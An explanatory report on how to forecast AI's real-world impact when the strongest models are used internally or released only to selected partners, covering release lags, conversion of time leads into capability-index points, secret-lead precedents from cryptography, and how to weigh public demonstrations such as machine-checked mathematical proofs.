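# Forecasting AI's real-world impact when the most important uses are not public

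## What is not public, and what a forecaster needs to know

An AI developer's staff usually test a new model for months, and often use it in their work, before the company sells access or publishes the model for download. Companies offer some models only to selected customers, and may never release a few. Forecasts of how AI will affect science, security or the economy rely mostly on the models that anyone can try, so they lack evidence mainly about the newest and strongest systems.

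Delaney and Acharya (2025) reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model capable of gold-medal results in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI planned to keep that model internal for months. A forecaster who tested GPT-5 that month and took the result as the limit of AI's mathematical ability would have underestimated what AI could already do.

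### Kinds of non-public use

Internal deployment means the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems that the developer reserves for itself. The wider definition suits a forecaster better, because a model on public sale can also do a great deal of work for its developer that sales figures don't record. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR gave a rare account of such work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays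 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A restricted release gives access only to selected customers, partners or governments. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced one on April 7 for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that is also restricted, with access only for vetted security and life-science organisations.

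Classified government use is the hardest kind to illustrate because outsiders can't check examples that are still classified. The public record mostly shows what access agencies have to AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divides the testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies can therefore have a model a month before the public does, and the order doesn't specify what they do with it beyond testing.

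Companies outside the AI industry also apply models to their own code and data and keep their methods private. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, is a partial example. It received Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme and ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Outsiders know this only because Cloudflare described it in a post on May 18, 2026, which sysdesign-wiki's *Anthropic Project Glasswing* quotes. A trading firm or drug developer with a comparable advantage has little reason to publish such a post.

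Finally, a developer can publish a model's results without releasing the model. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function that bears on how the prime numbers are spread. An unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic added that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude and released millions of lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean to verify it. Mills (2026),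 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, identifies the model as another unreleased version. Anthropic's August remark may well have been right about the techniques it concerned, but outsiders could not have learned from it that the larger result was little more than three months away.

### Why developers hold models back

Fear of misuse is the best documented reason for withholding a model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker with the same model could have searched for the same flaws. Anthropic therefore did not plan to make it generally available, and wanted to first develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

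The argument that companies will withhold models for commercial advantage rests more on their incentives than on what they have done so far. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors a tool that could speed up its own research. Stix and colleagues expect developers to cut back outside access as models learn to do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have. Both arguments date from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all kept selling new models since then, though the incentive may have affected when they released them.

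Rivals can copy a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces, or by training a cheaper model on its outputs, which engineers call distillation. Keeping a model private makes distillation very difficult because rivals have no outputs to train on, but it does much less to prevent theft. Delaney and Acharya point out that a thief who wants to reach the leading edge has to steal the internal model anyway, since the public one is months old.

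There is little evidence about cost beyond prices. Anthropic set its price for partners using Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text). It charges from $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, 32% of the earlier prices. Mythos Preview was probably expensive to run, but Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for restricting it.

Unfinished safety work became a prominent reason to withhold models when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing to hold it back. Anthropic's own steps could widen or narrow the gap between private and public models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models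 to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, which widens the gap if internal work continues. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which slows the private models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

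Outsiders have trouble checking such announcements. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

A government can also overrule a developer's decision about who gets access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both worldwide, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

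Forecasters should care why a developer limits or delays access to a model, because each reason implies something different about the model's ability. A restriction over misuse suggests that the model is strong in one dangerous field, but is little evidence of its ability in others. A model held back because it is expensive to run may be only slightly better than the public ones, and a delay for safety work may reflect the developer's standards as much as the model's abilities.

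### Capability, use and effect

Reports about AI often conflate what a model can do, how much people use it, and how that use changes the economy. Anthropic's security programme shows how much these can differ.

There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can find software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But few organisations were using it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2, 2026, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each, and that Anthropic was adding some 150 organisations.

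The economic effect is a different number again. A software flaw does its damage when an attacker exploits it, and finding one helps only if somebody fixes it in time. Suppose that maintainers fix half of the 10,000 flaws, and that attackers would otherwise have exploited one in a hundred of those:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50 attacks prevented.

If attackers would have exploited only one flaw in a thousand, the answer is five. These rates are invented to illustrate the point, and the count of flaws is consistent with either. Converting attacks into money also requires the loss per attack, which varies enormously.

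Some evidence of the effects of non-public uses is public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had spiked after Mythos, which suggests that a model few people could use had a publicly measurable effect. However, the number of disclosures does not show how much loss was avoided. Similarly, Delaney and Acharya reported that Google was generating over 25% of its new code with AI in 2025, which measures use but not how much more or better software Google produced.

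### Benchmarks and the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierMath, for example, consists of difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 reached 88% within months. Once scores are that close to the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years.

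Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the problem. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Where the same models have taken several tests, a statistical fit infers how hard each test is, and a model earns a higher index for doing well on the harder ones. An S-shaped curve links the index to the score on any one benchmark. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

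where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, a model ten points above the difficulty scores 88% and one twenty points above it scores 98%. The second ten points are as large a gain in ability as the first, yet they add only a quarter as much to the score.

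The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a forecaster will often want to convert them to months. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point is roughly 26 days of progress and eight points are about seven months.

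Converting a gap in points to a lag in months is imprecise. In 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, and Epoch AI estimates their lag at four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart in Epoch's figures, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The top score moves in jumps, and an average lag in time need not match an average gap in points, so an eight-point gap is best read as a lag of roughly four to nine months.

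The index can also mislead because developers can tune models to do well on known benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field. For forecasting the impact of private uses, its worst limit is coverage, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for a general score and outsiders can seldom test a private model. Epoch AI's table includes one system marked "Unreleased", Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no index score. Anthropic computes a version of the index for internal use, mostly from internal benchmarks, but those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a third-party page titled *Epoch AI*.

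### Elicitation and the two frontiers

A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and further training that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The public Claude Fable 5.2 and the non-public Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered.

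The distortion can be larger. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the system handed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have solved 90% of those tasks and the older model solved 60% (again, invented figures), the published score understated Fable 5's own score by 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 percentage points. A developer that runs its own model without safeguards, and with more computing power than any customer would pay for, can get results that the public cannot reproduce even with the same weights.

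The public frontier consists of the most capable models that anyone can buy or download at a given date. The private frontier consists of the most capable models in use anywhere at that date, released or not, so it is never behind the public frontier. A restricted release such as Mythos Preview advances only the private frontier, even if it is publicly announced.

### Two opposite errors

A model kept from the public is not necessarily far more capable than its competitors. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June it released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. Fable 5 scored 161 on the ECI, according to ProPakistani, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. One point is about a month of progress and is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167. Safeguards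 may have lowered Fable 5's score somewhat, and it beat GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but these numbers give little evidence that Anthropic had a large general lead.

The other error is to assume that what hasn't been announced doesn't exist. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on April 7. A forecaster who counted only announced models in late March would have missed the system that was then finding flaws in every major browser. Even after the announcement, Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws until they were fixed. In the meantime it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that let it prove later what it had known.

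In both cases the forecaster has to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the private lead were small. Suppose a large lead and a small one seem equally likely at first. If developers restrict a model in 90% of cases where the lead is large and 60% where it is small, a restriction multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and raises the probability of a large lead from 50% to 60%. If they say nothing in 80% of cases where the lead is large and 95% where it is small, silence lowers that probability from 50% to about 46%. These rates are guesses, but they would have to differ much more between the two cases for either a restriction or silence to settle the question. More direct evidence about the size of the lead, such as the claim by Mills's sources that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, can change the estimate much more if it is reliable.

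## Estimating how far unreleased models are ahead

An outsider can estimate the capability lead by working out how many months of progress separate the private frontier from the public one, then converting those months into points on a scale such as the ECI. Past releases are the obvious place to start because some have both a public release date and a known earlier date from when the model was still private. Unfortunately, the earlier date marks a different event in almost every case.

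### Release lags since GPT-4

A release lag is the time between a model's first real use inside its developer and its public release. Outsiders often don't know when that first use began, so the lags in the table start from the nearest event with a known date.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
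| o1 | First reports of Q\*, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Test results published, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Public release of a successor, Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Public release of Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Public release, September 1, 2026 | 12 weeks |
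| Claude Fable 5.2 | Public release of Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Public release, November 9, 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof | Proof announced, November 2026 | Unreleased on November 24, 2026 | Still running |
| Models affected by Anthropic's release pause | Unknown | Unreleased on November 30, 2026 | Still running |

The first two rows use estimates that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives in *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders). Both rows probably overstate how long OpenAI's staff had a useful model to themselves. A model still needs further training and testing when pretraining ends. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence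 Explosions*, 2026). The starting point is even less clear for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. News of the underlying research leaked to the press under the name Q\*. OpenAI had the idea at least ten months before its customers could use it, but a promising research result isn't yet a model that anyone can use.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview in widespread internal use for exactly six weeks before announcing it, according to the dates in the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results. Anthropic opened a first early version to widespread internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, and published the system card on April 7. Shlegeris gives a shorter interval of one month, while *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues,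 gives six weeks or more.

Most outsiders got only a description of the model that day. The first comparable model on general sale was Fable 5, fifteen weeks after internal use began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model is far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing software exploits, but that Fable 5 hands those tasks to Opus 4.8. The right lag therefore depends on what is being forecast. Outsiders waited six weeks to learn what Mythos Preview could do, and most customers waited roughly fifteen weeks for similar general ability. In June, they were still waiting for similar ability in offensive cybersecurity.

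For Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the table gives only the time since the previous general release, which is 12 and 10 weeks respectively. Anthropic dated Fable 5.1's system card September 1 and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later. Before that release, its engineers had used the 5.2 models to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The true lags are shorter than the table's figures if Anthropic begins using each model only after releasing the previous one, but outsiders can't assume that it does.

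The last two rows have no end date. A forecaster who averages only the completed lags leaves out the models that companies hold back longest, and so underestimates the typical lag.

### Why the lead may be small

A developer that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival whose model is nearly as good. Shlegeris thinks this pressure has shortened the lags. OpenAI could wait seven months with GPT-4 because it was well ahead, and he doubts it could do so again. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues gave a financial reason not to hold models back. AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, the founder said, and to do that they have to show investors growing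 revenue.

The gap between rivals is only indirect evidence of how far ahead their unreleased models are. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had a private model half a year ahead of what they sell, there could still be no gap between them. Competition gives both companies a reason to release, but they may still hold back, especially if both have the same reason to.

Shlegeris also estimates the information advantage of working inside an AI company. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with the private information an employee would normally get, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months from now. He would be indifferent at about n = 2.5. The company staff he has asked gave a similar median answer, although he hasn't run a proper survey.

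The 2.5-month figure measures the value of information for making AI go well, not the capability lead. Shlegeris considers knowledge of how companies train models for safety more important than early knowledge of what the models can do. On capabilities alone, he doubts that staff learn much sooner than outsiders, which suggests a lower figure. But he is a well-connected outsider who hears industry rumours, so the figure should be higher for a forecaster who relies on public documents. It should also be higher because an employee learns mainly about one company, while the private frontier is the best model at any of them. So 2.5 months is a reasonable guess for the low end of the lead at the time Shlegeris wrote, when Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview.

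### Why the lead may be large

The most direct evidence for a large lead is the Axios report Mills published on November 24, 2026. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described models "far more powerful" than the public ones and rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

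The report is good evidence that a gap exists but poor evidence of its size. Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only two weeks earlier, so the sources were presumably comparing the hidden models with a very recent public one. But "far more powerful" is imprecise, and a researcher impressed by a model's mathematics might use the phrase for a gap of four ECI points or of fifteen. The sources are also anonymous, and employees who saw nothing alarming had less reason to talk to a reporter. Mills also wrote that internal models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which rules out the most extreme readings.

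Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Amodei disclosed six days later, is further evidence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Since Anthropic had launches to delay, it probably has at least one nearly finished model that is better than its public ones, though Amodei didn't say how much better.

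This pause is different from Anthropic's delay in training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the training delay, although its headline refers to a release. If Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain a model, that model can't contribute to a hidden lead.

The training delay isn't the only measure that holds back the private side. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, and it plans to try the 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

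- If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.
- The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model underestimates this slightly.
- The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would push back the two kinds of automation by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months.

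A release pause, by contrast, lengthens the lag by as long as it lasts. The measures Anthropic has adopted would offset perhaps a few weeks of the lag added by a three-month pause. In the short run, the pretraining delay could offset more, because it may hold back the next private model by the full six weeks.

Governments can also widen the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post, argues that measures such as the US controls on Claude Fable and the US restrictions on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 do this unless they also slow development and internal use. The controls on Fable may have done some of both.

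Fear of copying is a less clear reason to expect a large lead. Fable 5 has filters for distillation attempts and for work that would accelerate frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. So Anthropic responded to the danger of copying by restricting some uses, but still sold the model. However, the filters create a lead in frontier AI development, because customers get less help with that work than Anthropic's own staff do.

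### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former staff of frontier AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. On the narrower question of whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 gave clear answers. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

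Their reasons were mostly economic. Twelve of the researchers mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own experiments. One thought $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. Six worried that capabilities would spread. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models. Another participant expected companies to compromise by never releasing their large base models and using them to train cheaper models for customers. The public would then get regular releases, but the unreleased models would stay ahead.

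These answers are weak evidence about the present. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they were predicting what companies would do with systems that didn't yet exist. Their predictions have since proved partly right. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it began selling a comparable model two months after the announcement.

Shlegeris expects competition to shrink insiders' advantage in the near term, but he expects it to grow eventually. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, that company will face less pressure to release, and the industry gossip that outsiders rely on might stop. Two months of inside information would also be more valuable, because more would happen in two months. His estimate of 2.5 months is therefore for a competitive industry in early or mid-2026, and forecasters shouldn't assume the same figure for 2027.

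### Secret leads in cryptography

In a few cases in cryptography, outsiders eventually learned how long a secret lead had lasted. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis realised by 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Academic researchers later reinvented all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ had therefore been ahead by about six years on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. It disclosed its work only in 1997 and seems to have made little practical use of it in the meantime.

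Differential cryptanalysis attacks ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted output. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in the 1970s, knew of the technique by 1974. The National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it and wanted it kept secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's discovery, and Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed the earlier discovery in 1994. IBM had chosen the cipher's unexplained tables of numbers to resist the attack. Outsiders could see the tables but didn't know of the attack, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

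The four leads lasted between two and 16 years, with a median of five. These figures give a rough base rate for the length of secret leads that later became public, but not the probability that a secret programme has a long lead, because too much is missing from the record. Measuring a lead requires the date of the secret discovery, which only insiders can supply, and the date when outsiders caught up. A lead that is still secret lacks the first date and may lack the second. The disclosures took 20 to 27 years, so a similar lead that began in 2010 would probably still be hidden. The record also omits secret programmes that never got ahead, since agencies have little reason to publicise them. Four long leads would be a rate of 20% if there were 20 comparable programmes and 1% if there were 400, and the public record is consistent with both.

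Leads in AI are probably shorter. GCHQ had no product to sell, very few people knew its secret, and anyone who talked could be prosecuted. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and compete for the same staff, and two dozen people discussed unreleased models with Axios. The cryptographic cases justify leaving some probability on a lead of a year or more, but treating five years as typical would be a mistake.

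### From months to capability

The conversion from time to capability is a multiplication:

lead in points = (lead in months ÷ 12) × points per year.

The table below uses a pace of 15 ECI points a year, rounded from the roughly 14 that Epoch AI's scores since September 2024 give. Using 14 would make a six-month lead 7 points instead of 7.5. The table's faster pace, 28.5 points a year, is 15 multiplied by 1.9, which is METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured that acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the index, so applying it to the public scale is only an illustration.

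| Lead in time | At 15 points a year | At 28.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3 points | 6 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 14 points |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. A six-month lead would be nearly as large as that gap at the ordinary pace, and almost twice as large at the faster pace. A 2.5-month lead at the ordinary pace would be less than half the gap, and smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A four-year lead, like GCHQ's on Cocks's method, would be 60 points, or three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but nothing in the Axios report suggests a lead that large.

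The S-shaped curve that links the index to benchmark scores can be used to convert these leads into success rates. If the best public model solves half of a set of tasks, then at the illustrative steepness of 0.2, a private model 3 points ahead would solve 65% of them, one 7.5 points ahead 82%, and one 14 points ahead 94%. A 3-point lead would make a model somewhat more useful. With a 14-point lead, a user could hand over work that previously failed half the time and expect it to fail about once in 17 attempts.

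Models also arrive in steps, which an average pace doesn't capture. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every ten weeks, uses it internally for six and then releases it. At 15 points a year, each model is about 2.9 points better than the last. The private frontier is then 2.9 points ahead for six weeks out of every ten and level with the public one for the other four. The average lead is 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.7 points, the same as six weeks of steady progress would give. But a forecaster estimating the lead on a particular date should expect either no lead or a full step.

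The step from one model to the next can also be much larger than the trend suggests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the company's internal index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after a chosen breakpoint as before it, depending on which of three previous models marked the break. The uncertainty was large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. Six weeks before April 7, a forecaster who multiplied a typical lag by the average pace would probably have underestimated the model Anthropic's staff were about to start using.

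For late 2026, a forecaster might give a 50% chance to a lead of 2.5 months, 35% to six months and 15% to a year. The first weight reflects competition and Shlegeris's estimate, the second reflects the Axios report and the release pause, and the third leaves room for faster research and for the kind of secret that cryptographers kept. These weights are guesses, and the expected lead is

0.50 × 2.5 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 12 = 5.15 months,

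or about 6 points at the ordinary pace and 12 at the faster one. Moving ten percentage points from the shortest lead to the longest adds almost a month to this estimate, while cutting the shortest lead from 2.5 months to 1.5 takes away only half a month. The choice of pace matters more than either, since it doubles the answer.

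## Judging what a public demonstration shows

The estimate of about five months is based mostly on release dates and what insiders have told reporters. Demonstrations can give more direct evidence, because developers sometimes publish what a model has done long before they sell the model. In a demonstration, an AI system's developer or user selects something the system has done and presents it publicly.

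One genuine success proves that the result is possible under the conditions that produced it. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, how much the attempt cost, how much people helped, or whether the system could do other tasks. Even a system that succeeds on its first attempt may have a low success rate. A system with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so at the usual 5% significance level, that success rules out only rates below 5%.

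A low rate matters much less where checking is cheap. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and a company runs it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

A model that is right about one time in twenty can still be useful if a computer can pick out the correct answer, as it can for a formal proof or a working software exploit. The company using it gets almost the same benefit as from a reliable model, at a higher price. But if an accountant has to check every answer by hand, the company pays for about twenty checks per correct answer and may be better off without the model. Once a demonstration shows that a model can do a task, a forecaster can therefore quickly conclude that it is useful in mathematics and security, but needs evidence of reliability for most office work.

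### A ranking of demonstrations

The table starts with the strongest evidence.

| Demonstration | What it can establish | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An output anyone can check | That the result is correct, whoever announced it | Does the output match the claim? What did people contribute? |
| A test that outsiders set and grade | A success rate on tasks the developer didn't choose | Could the model have seen the tasks? How much time and computing power did it get, and how many attempts? |
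| A test that the developer runs | A success rate under conditions only the developer can confirm | Which version took the test? Can customers get the same settings? Has an outsider repeated it? |
| A staged or edited showing | What the developer wants people to expect | Is it in real time? Who chose the inputs? How many takes were there? |

The ranking reflects how hard it would be for a false claim to go undetected, not how much a demonstration reveals about general ability. A machine-checked proof is almost impossible to fake, but it covers only one problem. A developer's test on a thousand ordinary tasks is easier to bias but may still be a better guide to ordinary work.

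### Outputs that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which took its general form in 1939, was about maps that use polynomials to move each point of a space to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally. According to the conjecture, the whole map can then be undone, so no two points land in the same place.

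On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

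Anyone can check by hand that two points collide. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

and the other two come to zero. Algebra software confirms in moments that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, said that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle, a separate proof checker.

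Mathematicians disagreed about what the counterexample revealed about AI. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", too many for people to search alone. But Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that trial and error would have found it. The determinant of a map like this could have some 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Fable, or Fable and Alpöge together, must have had a much better method. Alpöge's announcement didn't explain the method, and it credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with asking about the problem.

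Nobody can check the Riemann proof by hand. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, spent the next day on it and then declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. This matters because a formal proof can be valid and still prove something subtly different from what its title suggests.
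- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

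These checks settle whether the proof is correct but not how much of it is Claude's work, because a proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it. The best evidence of Claude's share is Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude then far outpaced him near the end. His published timeline starts on October 6. So the demonstration supports the claim that an expert number theorist and an unreleased model could prove the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. A forecaster who takes it as evidence that the model could have done so alone is going beyond what Alpöge said.

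Fable 5 was already on sale when Alpöge used it on the Jacobian conjecture, so that result is evidence about the public frontier, while the Riemann proof is evidence about the private one.

### Disputed credit

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, which would equal ten years of full-time human work if an agent did as much in an hour as a person, but nobody has established that. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

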